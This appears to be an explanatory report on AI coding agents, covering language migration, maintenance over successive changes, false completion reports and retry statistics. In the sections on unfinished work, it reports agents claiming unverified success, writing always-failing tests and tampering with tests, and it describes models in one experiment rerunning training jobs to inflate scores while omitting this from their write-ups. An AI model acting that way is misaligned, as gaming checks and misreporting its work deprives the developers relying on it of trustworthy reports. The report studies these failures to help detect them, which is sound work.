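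Anthropic's (2026) guide to moving whole programs between programming languages describes a more developed version of O'Neil's approach. An Anthropic engineer used Claude Code to convert Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from Zig to Rust. The agents produced about a million lines in under two weeks, for around $165,000. All of Bun's existing tests passed before the merge, and 19 regressions turned up afterward.

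The work starts with a rulebook for translating each pattern, a map of which files depend on which, and a list of "gaps" where direct translation won't work. Agents try the rules on a few files, and the team discards the output and improves the rules. Then the agents translate everything. A script identifies the remaining work by checking which output files exist, so the work can stop and restart without relying on an agent's memory or its report that it has finished.

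After that, each compiler error becomes a task for an agent, then each crash, then each failed test. If the same mistake keeps appearing, the team corrects the rule that caused it and has the agents regenerate the affected files. O'Neil's script also kept track of the files and gave the agent a compiler, but it had no step for turning a problem in one file into a rule for the others.

Much of this would suit a linter migration. The missing rules would be the gap inventory, and the new linter's findings would be the queue. But an agent can cheat more easily on linter findings than on failed tests, because one suppression comment removes a finding from the queue. Anthropic also recommends testing the judge by running it on deliberately broken code, and the 60 planted files test a linter in the same way.

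The guide is a vendor's account of its own product, and the projects it covers had unusually good ways to check the result. In another project, an engineer moved a Python program to TypeScript and compared the two versions' output on seven realistic tasks. A linter migration can be checked against the original program in a similar way, since the program should normally behave the same before and after.

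### Should the agent write a codemod or edit the files?

A codemod is better than an agent when the same change applies in many places and syntax alone is enough to identify them. It makes the same edit every time, costs almost nothing to rerun and produces repetitive changes that reviewers can read quickly. At the 30 cents per file that O'Neil paid, having an agent edit 80 files in each of 50 repositories would cost $1,200, and reviewers would have 4,000 separately written edits to check.

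The codemod should parse the code, which Copilot's failed shortcut in the Flow conversion did not do. In his description of the Tailwind import change, O'Neil told the model to use a parser. His team reviewed the changes but not the script. That kind of review reveals wrong edits but not missed ones, so someone also needs to search for the old pattern afterward.

Direct editing makes more sense when the right change depends on what the code is for, or when there are only a few places to change. For example, an agent couldn't use a simple pattern to decide what a program should do when a value is missing. In tests by Joos and colleagues, an older tool could attempt only 62 of the 1,000 warnings because it had hand-written fixes for just 30 rules. Mao and colleagues think ordinary scripts could have handled some of WhatsApp's lint warnings, but nobody had written those scripts, and asking a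 model was easier.

Agents are also making codemods easier to write. *SPELL* (2026) describes a system that uses a model to produce examples of a migration, checks them, and turns them into reusable scripts. The system produced correct scripts for a variety of Python library migrations.

Most linter migrations need both scripted changes and agent edits. The linter's automatic fixes should run first, followed by codemods for the remaining repetitive findings, and an agent can edit whatever is left. If the scripted changes are in a separate commit, a reviewer can rerun the scripts to confirm that they produce the same result, which leaves more time to review the agent's edits and suppressions.

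## What happens when agents build on their own earlier changes?

Agents do worse when they build on their own earlier work than when they build on code that a project's developers wrote. Most of the drop in performance seems to come from mistakes that nobody caught at the time. Evidence is mixed on whether agents' code is also harder to build on when it works.

One-off tests can't reveal either problem. In DEPBENCH, for example, every task starts from the developers' code, and no one builds on the agent's version after grading. A narrow, clumsy repair scores the same as a good one if both pass. In a real project, the team merges the repair, and the next change has to work with it. Programmers use the term "technical debt" for the extra work such shortcuts create later.

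*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from parse_crontab, a Python library that works out when scheduled jobs should next run. The task was to make its `CronTab` class work in Python 3, which had dropped the older `xrange` function in favor of `range`. The project's developer added a few lines at the top of the file that made `xrange` another name for `range` throughout the file. Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rewrote only the old calls inside `next()`, a method the task used. Both versions passed the tests for this task and the next one.

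The third task was to accept "sun" as the end of a range of weekdays. By then, commits from the project's history had added more code that used `xrange`. The agent solved the task when it started from the developer's earlier changes, but failed 8 of the 10 tests when it started from its own. Those tests failed because code unrelated to weekdays used `xrange`, which did not exist in that version. A benchmark that stopped after the first task would have scored the two versions as equal.

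### Writing a package's next release

*SWE-Chain* (Lam, Wang et al., 2026) tested agents on much longer sequences. Its 12 chains of consecutive releases come from nine Python packages, including Flask and pytest, and contain 155 version steps in total.

In SWE-Chain, the agent writes the next version of a package, whereas the js-wacz upgrade involves adapting a project to a new version of somebody else's package. For example, the agent receives the code of pytest 8.2.0, a program for running Python tests, and a specification for version 8.2.1. One requirement is that pytest no longer crash when it finds an unrelated folder it has no permission to read. The agent then writes 8.2.2 starting from its own 8.2.1.

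Each step begins a new session, so the agent has its earlier code but no record of writing it. The researchers remove the package's test suite before the agent starts and run the tests themselves afterward. If the tests hit errors such as a failed import, the agent gets a report and one chance to fix them.

Lam and colleagues score the results with three measures:

```
resolving = R / (R + U)
precision = R / (R + B)
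F1        = 2R / (2R + B + U)

R = tests of the new behavior that pass after the step
U = tests of the new behavior that still fail
B = old tests that passed before the step and fail after it
```

Suppose a release has 40 tests of new behavior, and the agent's version passes 24 of them but breaks 6 old tests. Resolving is 24/40, or 60%. Precision is 24/30, or 80%. F1, which combines the two, is 48/70, or 69%. Precision is calculated from the 24 new passes and the 6 broken tests, so it doesn't show what share of the old tests broke. If the package had 2,000 old tests, that share would be 0.3%.

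The nine configurations averaged a 44.8% resolving rate, 65.4% precision and 50.2% F1. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code did best, with 60.8%, 80.6% and 68.5% respectively, which is close to the example above. It cost about $150 per chain. Average resolving rates also varied by package, from 23.3% on the hardest chain to 68.5% on the easiest.

Much of the breakage seems to have been avoidable. On one of the two pytest chains, Lam and colleagues varied the detail in the specification. When it listed only the problems to solve, the precision of Claude Opus 4.7 was 7.8%. When it also described the expected behavior and what had to stay the same, precision rose to 88.1%, while the resolving rate rose only from 62.6% to 66.1%. GPT-5.5's precision rose similarly. This was a single run on a single chain, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact numbers, but adding a sentence about what must not change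 takes very little effort.

The paper's charts show agents progressing smoothly through small releases, then missing more requirements at larger ones, where the gaps between agents widen. The paper doesn't measure a rate of decline along a chain. Larger releases require more work, so agents could miss more requirements even if their earlier code did no harm. To separate the effect of release size from that of the agents' earlier code, Lam and colleagues would have had to rerun each step from the official previous release.

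The measures also leave out some of the lasting damage. If an agent breaks an old test in the third step and never repairs it, the test lowers precision only for that step. In later steps, the test fails both before and after the agent's changes, so the formulas don't count it.

### The same task from two starting points

Pan and colleagues compared how agents perform when they build on their own earlier changes and when they build on the developers' changes, a comparison that SWE-Chain lacks. They assembled 100 episodes from the histories of 50 Python projects, each with three maintenance tasks in their original order. The agent attempts the second and third tasks twice, once from each starting point, with the same instructions, time limits and hidden tests. Five coding systems, including Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, each ran with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which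 produced 1,996 pairs of results.

Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the later tasks when they started from their own code (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2), and all ten combinations of system and model did worse. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop. On the first task, where both runs start from identical code, agents solved 1.8 points more in the runs that would go on to build on their own code. The drop grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third.

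The gap widens to 14.0 points if success also requires the tests from earlier tasks to pass. The table uses this stricter definition.

| Later tasks | Number | Success from developers' code | Success from the agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Agent's code already fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Agent's code passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

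In about two-thirds of the pairs, the agent's code was already failing an earlier test when the new task began. Part of the 14-point gap therefore follows from the definition of success, because an agent that inherits a failing test has to fix the old fault as well as do the new task. The tests are hidden, so the agent isn't told that the fault exists. In 28% of the pairs that began with a failing test, there was hardly any agent code to blame, because the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task.

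But the inherited faults also made the new work harder. In the same 1,349 pairs, agents solved the new task itself 7.6 points less often when they started from their own code than when they started from the developer's. A case from unidiff, a Python library for reading patches, shows how this can happen. The first task was to add a function that creates a `PatchSet` object from text. The developer wrapped the text so that the library could read it like an open file. Claude Code split the text into lines, which removed the line endings, and it failed the hidden tests. The next task was to let `PatchSet` accept text directly. Claude Code wrapped the text and passed when it started from the developer's version, but when it started from its own, it reused its line-splitting code and failed again.

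When the agent's code passed all the earlier tests, the disadvantage disappeared. After Pan and colleagues removed the few tasks that earlier changes had already solved, agents did 2.7 points better starting from their own code than from the developers' code, with an interval from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points better. They conclude that the debt agents leave behind is mainly failing tests, and that agents' working code is as good a starting point as the developers'. I find this fairly convincing for short sequences, but the developers' version of a typical task changed only 17 lines in one file, so two earlier changes gave the agents little opportunity to write messy code.

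### Breaking old tests over many rounds

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) follows agents over longer stretches of development. Its 100 tasks come from 68 Python repositories, and each spans two real versions of a project, on average 233 days and 71 commits apart. One agent, the "architect", studies the tests that the current code fails and writes up to five requirements. A second agent, the "programmer", edits the code to meet them. The cycle repeats up to 20 times.

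A regression here is a test that passed before a change and fails after it. Most of the 20 models avoided regressions throughout a task less than a quarter of the time. Only two models, both versions of Claude Opus, did so more than half the time.

These rates are probably worse than a team would see in practice because, unlike most coding agents, the programmer agent could read the tests but wasn't allowed to run them. SWE-CI is therefore better evidence of how often an agent's first attempt breaks something than of how often the breakage would remain if the agent could run the tests.

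The evidence that agents broke things more often as the work went on is also weak. Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models. If each model had been equally likely to go either way, 12 or more would show an increase about a quarter of the time. The agents also tended to meet the easy requirements first, which left harder ones for the later rounds.

### Results from newer models

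Newer models still have the problem. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each of the 73 tasks takes one feature from a real project's history and divides it into two to ten stages. The agent builds each stage on its own earlier code, without being told whether the previous stage passed. The tasks involve developing features, so the results are only a rough guide to routine maintenance.

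Claude Opus 5.5 passed 83.6% of first stages but completed only 49.3% of whole features. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 67.1% and 37.0%. Some drop is inevitable because an agent can fail at each additional stage.

What happened after a failure is more informative. Across all ten agents, the tests of new behavior passed in 70.2% of stages that followed a successful stage and in 22.6% of those that followed a failed one. Some features are simply harder throughout, but that explains only part of the gap. When Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same feature, the rates were 72.6% and 29.0%. (Weaker agents are more likely to have failed the previous stage, so this comparison still isn't perfect.)

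From the second stage on, agents that had passed every earlier stage passed the next one about 67% to 78% of the time, with no sign of a decline. This fits Pan and colleagues' finding that an agent can build on its own code well enough when that code is correct. But the runs that got this far probably had easier features, which could hide a modest decline.

Agents rarely went back and fixed an earlier failure. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent did not notice anything wrong. Agents noticed a problem in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them, so noticing errors seems to be a bigger obstacle than repairing them. Among runs in which the finished feature worked, only 3.3% had broken something that worked before the feature was added. This rate may be low partly because these agents, unlike the programmer agent in SWE-CI, could run tests as they worked.

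### Is the problem agents' code, or any code written without seeing what comes next?

Human developers can't foresee every later change either, so a sensible change they make today will sometimes fit poorly with one they need next month. To show that agents' code is worse in this respect, researchers would need to have human developers complete the first task without knowing what came next, and then have agents continue from that code, which none of these studies did.

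The comparisons Pan and colleagues did make favor the original developers. They kept only episodes in which the developers' changes passed every test, but they kept the agents' failures. The later tasks and many of the tests also came from the same project history, so they suit the developers' names and conventions. In the parse_crontab case, the later code used `xrange` because the developer had made that name available. If the project had contained the agent's version instead, whoever wrote the later code would have got an error on the first run and switched to `range`.

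This advantage doesn't explain the whole difference. About a quarter of the inherited failures in the study involved missing names or functions that took different arguments. When Pan and colleagues looked only at cases where the inherited code ran but gave wrong results, agents starting from their own code still had a 4.4-point lower success rate on new tasks.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that agents' code can pass the tests and still be harder for agents to build on, in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*. They deleted the contents of functions in real projects and had an agent write them again. If the new version passed all the tests that the original passed, an agent then tried to resolve a real issue, such as a bug report, starting from each version. The models were Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5, all now outdated. Across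 four benchmarks, agents did worse when starting from the agent-written version in 12 of the 16 comparisons. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7.

Standard measures of code complexity didn't predict which version would do better. Differences in how the code handled bad input and errors were a better guide. For example, an agent's function might return a default value where the original stopped with an error. When the two versions differed in this way, the odds that only the human-written one led to success were 1.83 times as high as when they didn't. But an AI judge traced the failing test to such a difference in only about a fifth of the failures that Patel and colleagues examined, so most of the gap remains unexplained.

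The original code had an advantage here too, because the issues described problems in that code and the tests checked the developers' own fixes. As in DEPBENCH, a reasonable repair can fail such tests if it differs from the developer's. This advantage and the older models could each explain some of the disagreement with Pan and colleagues.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by having agents write programs from scratch, with requirements that arrived one stage at a time. The tests check only a program's external behavior, so agents don't have to match a developer's design. In 77% of the agents' runs, complexity became more concentrated in functions that were already complicated. In one program written by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages.

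Code maintained by people also deteriorates. The same concentration rose in 53% of the 473 Python repositories that Orlanski and colleagues examined, though about five times more slowly per step. This suggests that agents add to a problem that growing software already has. The difference in speed is hard to interpret because the agents were rapidly expanding small new programs, while the people were mostly editing established ones. Instructions to avoid bloated code made agents' initial code cleaner but usually didn't stop the later decline.

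It's unclear how much extra work this untidiness causes. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compared Claude Code's work on matched cleaner and messier code and found only modest savings in effort on the cleaner versions. Nobody has tested whether those savings would add up over a year of maintenance.

Pan and colleagues advise teams to protect later maintenance by running the tests from earlier tasks after every agent change, and say that this doesn't require reviewing the code for style or structure. The testing advice is well supported, but the claim about review goes further than the evidence, because agents did all the follow-up work in these experiments. A person looking for a bug in a 240-line function may rely more on its structure than an agent does.

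## Why do agents report unfinished work as finished?

Coding agents often report that a job is complete when part of it is missing or wrong. Usually they have done real work and then accepted weak evidence that it succeeded. Their training may also have rewarded them for sounding successful, though the evidence for that is less direct. A developer who gave an agent a job to avoid checking hundreds of files then has to decide whether to check them.

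### A race against Claude Code

In early 2026 a programmer raced Claude Code at a tedious maintenance job and posted the result online. The job involved a web service with more than a million lines of PHP code, built with the Laravel framework. The programmer was considering moving the service from Apache, where the program started afresh for every request, to Swoole, which keeps parts of the program in memory between requests. Anything the program stored while answering one user might then leak into its answer to the next. The programmer was particularly worried about singletons, which are objects that a program creates once and shares.

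The programmer asked Claude Code for an exhaustive list of places where this could happen, with a failing test for as many as practical. The request included one known leak, instructions for running the tests, and examples of earlier scripts that searched the code for problem patterns. Claude Code worked in a container on its own copy of the project. The programmer did the same job in a text editor, using no AI except Copilot, and finished in about four hours even with frequent pauses to give Claude Code more instructions. Claude Code still had not finished after around seven hours and 100 million tokens. By then it had wrongly declared several times that the codebase was safe for the move.

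The agent first searched the text of the code for suspicious patterns and found a few. It wrote two tests, confirmed that they failed, and reported two "CRITICAL" problems. The programmer later noticed that both tests amounted to `assertFalse(true)`, which fails whatever the program does. The tests met the request for failing tests, but a useful test would fail when requests share memory and pass otherwise. In the same report, the agent stated that the application had no singletons that kept data between requests, although the programmer had supplied one as the example.

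When the programmer objected, Claude Code wrote one script to list the singletons and another to list objects that hold their own data, then looked for items on both lists. It found none, concluded that there were no leaks, and announced success again. But a script must have been broken, because a working search would have found the known example.

Several more rounds went the same way. Claude Code didn't check what its tools produced, so the programmer had to work out which tool was faulty, and Claude Code would then write a new one instead of repairing it. More than 30 stray files accumulated in the repository. Claude Code finally produced a complete list of a few hundred places that needed individual checking. The programmer's own script for this step was about 40 lines long.

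Claude Code did better in a follow-up. It built a working 4,000-line system that recorded the project's types and shared objects in a database. The core of the system was a thin wrapper around an existing code-analysis tool. Claude Code then had trouble getting Laravel to process a simulated web request. Once it had a template for that, it wrote working tests for five of the seven leaks the programmer had managed to test, plus one the programmer had suspected but couldn't demonstrate. It still needed prodding when it declared the work finished too soon.

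The trial involved one task and one programmer, who was also supervising the other contestant, and Anthropic has since superseded the model. The programmer had expected to lose, and reports that Claude usually handles work of this difficulty without trouble. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how often agents fail like this, but it gives an unusually detailed record of how such a failure happens.

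### How often reports are wrong

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled reports from real sessions between developers and agents, one per session. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or didn't support.

Anthropic reported a much lower figure for its own model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, covers 886 everyday uses inside the company. In 16 of them (1.8%), the model reported work as done or verified when it wasn't, and in another 41 (4.6%) it stated an unverified guess as fact. The two studies counted different things, which probably explains much of the gap. Anthropic used a model to look for clear problems, including mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make.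 Yang and colleagues checked each claim in a report, so a single overstatement in an otherwise accurate summary counted.

Agents rarely seem to invent work outright. Yang and colleagues also classified 339 false or unsupported claims that agents admitted to after a user challenged them, and 69% of these overstated what real work had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request it was supposed to update hadn't changed. The collection includes only claims that users noticed, so it probably underrepresents subtler errors. Sorting out a claim typically took three more messages from the user and about six minutes of the agent's time, which is much less trouble than merging the mistake would cause.

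Agents' final reports are more reliable when they admit failure than when they claim success. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build and improve other agents, then compared their final reports with the records of what they did. Nine reports contradicted the records, and all nine claimed the work was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the records. A reviewer can therefore usually believe an agent that reports a problem and spend the time checking reports that don't mention one.

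### A weak definition of done

An agent has to decide when to stop, and it often bases that decision on a check that covers only part of the request. In one session that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent ran the linter Biome and kept only the output lines containing "Checked". The remaining line showed that Biome had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and the agent told the user "All clean." Later validation found a formatting error. Biome can print the same line alongside errors, so the line showed only that Biome had run.

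Anthropic describes a similar case in which Claude edited a workflow that produces a revenue report. Claude ran several checks without executing the code, skipped the instruction to run the workflow, and reported that the change was "verified end-to-end". The user ran the workflow immediately and got an error. In *AgentSWE*, some agents ran their code but then edited it again. GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a final file that differed from every version it had run.

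Asking the agent to check again doesn't necessarily help. In a session from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a developer asked the agent to confirm, item by item, that a feature worked. The agent replied that all ten tasks were in place, but the developer immediately hit an error because the database lacked a column the feature needed.

### Tests too weak to support the claim

Some agents pass a check by weakening it, as in the 5.6% of failed DEPBENCH runs that involved tampering with tests. But a test can be too weak even without tampering. In another session that Yang and colleagues examined, a plugin hung when its host program started. The agent rebuilt the plugin, ran a startup test that passed in 19 milliseconds, and assured the user that the program should start normally. But the test had used a stand-in for the host program's real services, and the plugin still hung when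 the user tried again.

An existing test can also become too weak when the code around it changes. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents notice this, using TEBench, a benchmark of 314 changes from ten Java projects. The agent receives the project after the developers changed the code but before they updated the tests, and must update the tests itself.

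One of the changes alters 12 lines of jsoup, a library for reading HTML. It corrects the layout of jsoup's output so that a link at the start of a block goes on its own indented line even when blank space comes before it. The example contains all three kinds of outdated testing that Shang and colleagues distinguish. Their F1 score combines the share of necessary test changes that an agent found with the share of its test changes that were necessary.

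| Kind | Meaning | In jsoup | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking | The test fails after the change | Three tests expect the old layout | 59.9% |
| Missing | No test covers the new behavior | Nothing checks that the indentation is consistent | 52.9% |
| Stale | The test passes but no longer checks the behavior properly | `unwrap()` removes line breaks before comparing results | 35.8% |

Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode all repaired the three breaking tests in jsoup, but none of them updated `unwrap()`. In the recorded Codex run, Codex ran one test file, fixed the failure it found there, and added a new test that covered part of the new behavior. It then ran the full suite, found two more failures in a different part of the project, and fixed those. Every test then passed and the tests exercised enough of the changed code, so Codex stopped without updating `unwrap()`.

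Shang and colleagues call this an "execute-fail-fix" loop. Each repair starts from a failure, and a stale test doesn't fail, so running the suite more often would not have led Codex to `unwrap()`. Measuring coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute, doesn't help either, because a test can execute a line and then discard the part of the result that changed. TEBench's instructions included a warning that passing tests were not enough, but the seven configurations still scored between 33% and 37% on stale tests.

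These scores are somewhat harsh because the benchmark treats the developer's edits as the right answer, and some edits to passing tests may have been optional. The models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, are also no longer current. A newer model may be better at working out which tests a change has made stale, but it would have to read them to do so. The js-wacz tests have a similar weakness, since they still pass even though glob no longer sorts its results.

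### Trusting an empty search

The empty list in the Laravel trial is a different kind of mistake, because no test was involved. Claude Code had a known example and didn't use it to check the search. The programmer usually starts with a result that a correct tool must produce, writes the tool, and looks for that result in the output.

Anthropic reports a more serious case of the same mistake. An employee had just launched a change to a live service and asked Claude to monitor it. Claude searched the logs for one error name, found no occurrences, and reported "no error signal at all" while 77,000 errors accumulated under other names. Finding no matches is good evidence that there are no errors only if the search would have caught them. Claude could have checked this by first listing every error name in the logs.

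### Stopping early

Agents also stop before they have looked at everything. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service. All the files for each job fit within the model's context window. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, even though seeing a single line unique to a file counted as opening it. Agents read every line in only 19.3% of runs.

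TEBench also suggests that agents don't match their effort to the job. When the developer had changed only one test, agents changed about 3.6 on average, and they changed a similar number when the job called for many more.

Stopping early explains why work is incomplete, but not why the report is wrong, since an agent that stops early can say so. In the study by Smyth and colleagues, agents disclosed the gap in 19.6% of the incomplete reviews. In most of the rest, they falsely claimed a complete review, and in the others they didn't mention the gap.

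An experiment with six of the models separated leaving work unfinished from failing to disclose it. When Smyth and colleagues required the agents to use subagents, more reviews covered every file. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, between 83% and 100% didn't disclose the gaps, depending on the model. More capable models in the same family were no more likely to disclose them. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior, so the rates are probably lower in routine work.

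### Does training reward the appearance of success?

AI companies train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. If the grader can't distinguish finished work from a convincing claim to have finished, it rewards both. A false claim saves little effort on an easy task but a lot on a long and tedious one.

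The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI, which attributed false claims by o3, an earlier model, to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful, according to Smyth and colleagues. OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. Yet the later GPT-5.6 models were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The correction may have been too narrow, or something else may also cause the behavior. Smyth and colleagues did not test the cause, but they suggest that if the training tasks were easy enough that models always did the work they reported, the models would never have learned that doing the work and reporting it are different things.

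Epoch AI, a research group, found that agents exaggerated their results despite having evidence that the results were poor. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips to invent a better method for training language models. The more successful model's method achieved 15% of the gain from a recent human method. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives random variation more chances to make a useless method look good. Their transcripts show that they recognized this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's omitted them. Both write-ups also presented the methods as newer than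 they were.

Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior. But the case differs from the Laravel trial, where nothing suggests that Claude Code knew its empty list was wrong.

Training can probably reduce the problem as well as cause it. Anthropic gave its models transcripts of coding sessions that contained obvious failures, such as failing tests, and asked them to summarize the work. Its older models omitted the failures more than half the time. Mythos 5 omitted them much less often, though slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic cautions that these transcripts are shorter than those of real sessions with similar failures.

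### Evidence an agent can't simply assert

An agent can write the same confident report whether it trusted a broken search or learned to please a grader, so a developer needs evidence independent of that report. To support a claim that the tests pass, the harness can record each command, its result and the exact state of the files at the time. If the files have changed since the last test run, as they had in the GPT-5.6 Sol case, the claim is unverified until the tests run again.

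The evidence that a new test works is that it gives different results on faulty and correct code. In the Laravel project, this would mean running each test twice, once with memory shared between requests and once without. The two `assertFalse(true)` tests would have failed both times, showing that they don't detect the fault. Running old tests on the code from before and after a change can also help find stale ones, since a test of the changed behavior should give different results. The `unwrap()` test passes on both versions, but so do many tests unrelated to the change, so someone still has to read the tests that pass on both.

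The best evidence that an agent has completed a search or review is that it finds problems the developer planted. The developer adds problems of the kind the agent should find, then checks how many appear in its results. The 60 planted files for testing a linter migration use the same idea. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in all five of their review jobs. They first confirmed that a model could find each defect when given only the relevant files, and that it stopped reporting the defect once they removed it. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had fully read and 1.8% of the others, so the planted defects were a good test of whether an agent had read the relevant files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

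One known case can expose only a badly broken search. Suppose a search finds 80% of the real problems, and the planted ones are equally hard to find. The chance that it recovers every plant, and so looks perfect, depends on how many there are:

| Planted cases | Chance of recovering all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 20 | 1% |

The recovery rate also gives a rough estimate of how many problems remain. If an agent finds 17 of 20 planted problems and 340 real ones, the 85% recovery rate suggests about 400 real problems in total, with 60 not yet found. With only 20 planted problems the uncertainty is large, and the real total could plausibly be from about 360 to 530.

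The agent shouldn't know which cases are planted, because it could then write a search that finds those and little else. The developer should add them to a separate copy of the project without the Git history, since a commit there would reveal them, and discard that copy afterward.

Planted problems test only for the kinds that somebody thought to plant, so they should cover as many kinds as possible. Before it began searching in the Laravel trial, Claude Code correctly listed the places where data could persist: global variables, static class variables, singletons and the objects they depend on, and database connections. The programmer could have hidden a few leaks of each kind, then checked which kinds were missing from the results to learn which search to fix.

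## How does success on single steps add up over a whole job?

Suppose an agent completes half of the upgrades a team gives it. The team could run the failed ones again, or have a person find out what went wrong. The better choice depends on whether the agent fails because of occasional slips, which a second run would probably avoid, or because it can't do one of the steps. Studies that repeat the same task several times suggest that both kinds of failure are common.

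### Two ways to fail half the time

If an upgrade takes eight steps, an agent gets each step right 92% of the time, and one mistake ruins the job, the agent has about a 51% chance of completing the upgrade (0.92^8). This assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another. Under the same assumptions, the chance of success falls to 26% at 16 steps, and even an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete only 37% of 100-step jobs.

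Only mistakes that the agent never repairs count against its success on the whole job. Agents often mistype a command, read the error and correct it on the next turn, so multiplying the success rates of individual commands would make agents look much less reliable than they are.

In the blocking-step model, half of all jobs contain a step the agent cannot do, and the other half succeed. The programmer who raced Claude Code proposed this explanation after the agent handled most parts of a four-hour job but got stuck on one.

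A benchmark that runs every job once would score about 50% under either model. Two other measures can tell them apart. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If every try at every job has the same chance p of success, then:

```
pass@k = 1 - (1 - p)^k
pass^k = p^k
```

With independent errors and p rounded to 50%, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds (pass@3) is about 88%, and the chance that all three succeed (pass^3) is about 13%. With blocking steps, both are 50%, because each job either succeeds on every attempt or fails on every attempt.

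### When a retry helps

Retries work well when errors are independent, and retrying single steps works better than retrying the whole job. If a check catches each wrong step and the agent retries it once, the failure rate per step drops from 8% to 0.64%, and the eight-step job succeeds 95% of the time. Allowing two attempts at the whole job instead would give a success rate of only 76%.

Retrying a blocking step just wastes money. A person has to find the step and supply what is missing, such as the template that let Claude Code continue in the Laravel trial, or a decision about what the program should do.

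Retries can also do harm if the check is poor. Suppose a wrong change passes the tests 20% of the time. If an agent tries three times at a job it cannot do, there is a 49% chance that at least one of its wrong answers passes. A team that reruns an agent until the tests pass may therefore accept a wrong change instead of seeing that the agent failed.

### What repeated runs show

The 100 upgrades in *Who Broke Me?* are a convenient test because the agent using qwen3-coder tried each one three times and passed about half on average.

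| | Passes at least one of three tries | Passes all three |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 88% | 13% |
| Blocking step in half the jobs | 50% | 50% |
| Actual upgrades | 68% | 33% |
| Mixture of the two models | 69% | 31% |

The mixture in the last row assumes that the agent always completes a quarter of the jobs, never completes another quarter, and has a 50% chance on each try at the rest. Other mixtures would fit too, but this one helps in deciding when to stop retrying. After one failure, the next try has a 25% chance of success. That chance falls to 17% after two failures and 10% after three, because most of the jobs still failing by then are ones the agent can't do.

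*SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of coding work beyond resolving issues, also ran each task three times. Many of the models it tested failed roughly half the tasks on every try. The share of tasks passed on all three tries (pass^3) was only a third to a half of the share passed at least once (pass@3). For a model with a pass@3 of 50%, that means a pass^3 of 17% to 25%. If the model had the same chance of passing each task, that chance would be 21%, and it would pass all three tries less than 1% of the time. Tasks clearly differ a lot in how hard they are for a given agent. Even so, of the tasks that such a model passed at least once, it passed no more than half on all three tries.

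Most failures in *AgentLens* (2026) seem to be slips. It ran one configuration five times on 32 test cases, of which 15 passed every time, one failed every time and 16 varied. An agent with an 86% chance of passing each case would produce almost exactly this result, so retries would have been well worthwhile. Half of the cases varied, though *AgentLens* describes the variation as concentrated in a small set of unstable cases. The researchers chose a mid-range model, GLM-5.1, because they expected it to be inconsistent. Its overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale across runs, so a steady total can hide a lot of variation in individual cases.

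*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) summarizes the largest set of repeated runs, by Bjarnason and colleagues. They ran six configurations ten times each, at two settings of the model's randomness, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Scores from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). Ten runs would typically spread over about 7 points if every task were a coin flip, and would all be identical if every outcome were fixed. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that it takes about nine runs to detect a real improvement of 2 points and about 36 to detect an improvement of 1 point.

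Most benchmarks run each task once, which isn't enough to tell whether an agent failed because of a blocking step or by chance. DEPBENCH has 65 tasks that no configuration completed. These may contain blocking steps, but if each of the ten configurations had a 10% chance of completing a task, all ten would still fail it 35% of the time.

### Time horizons

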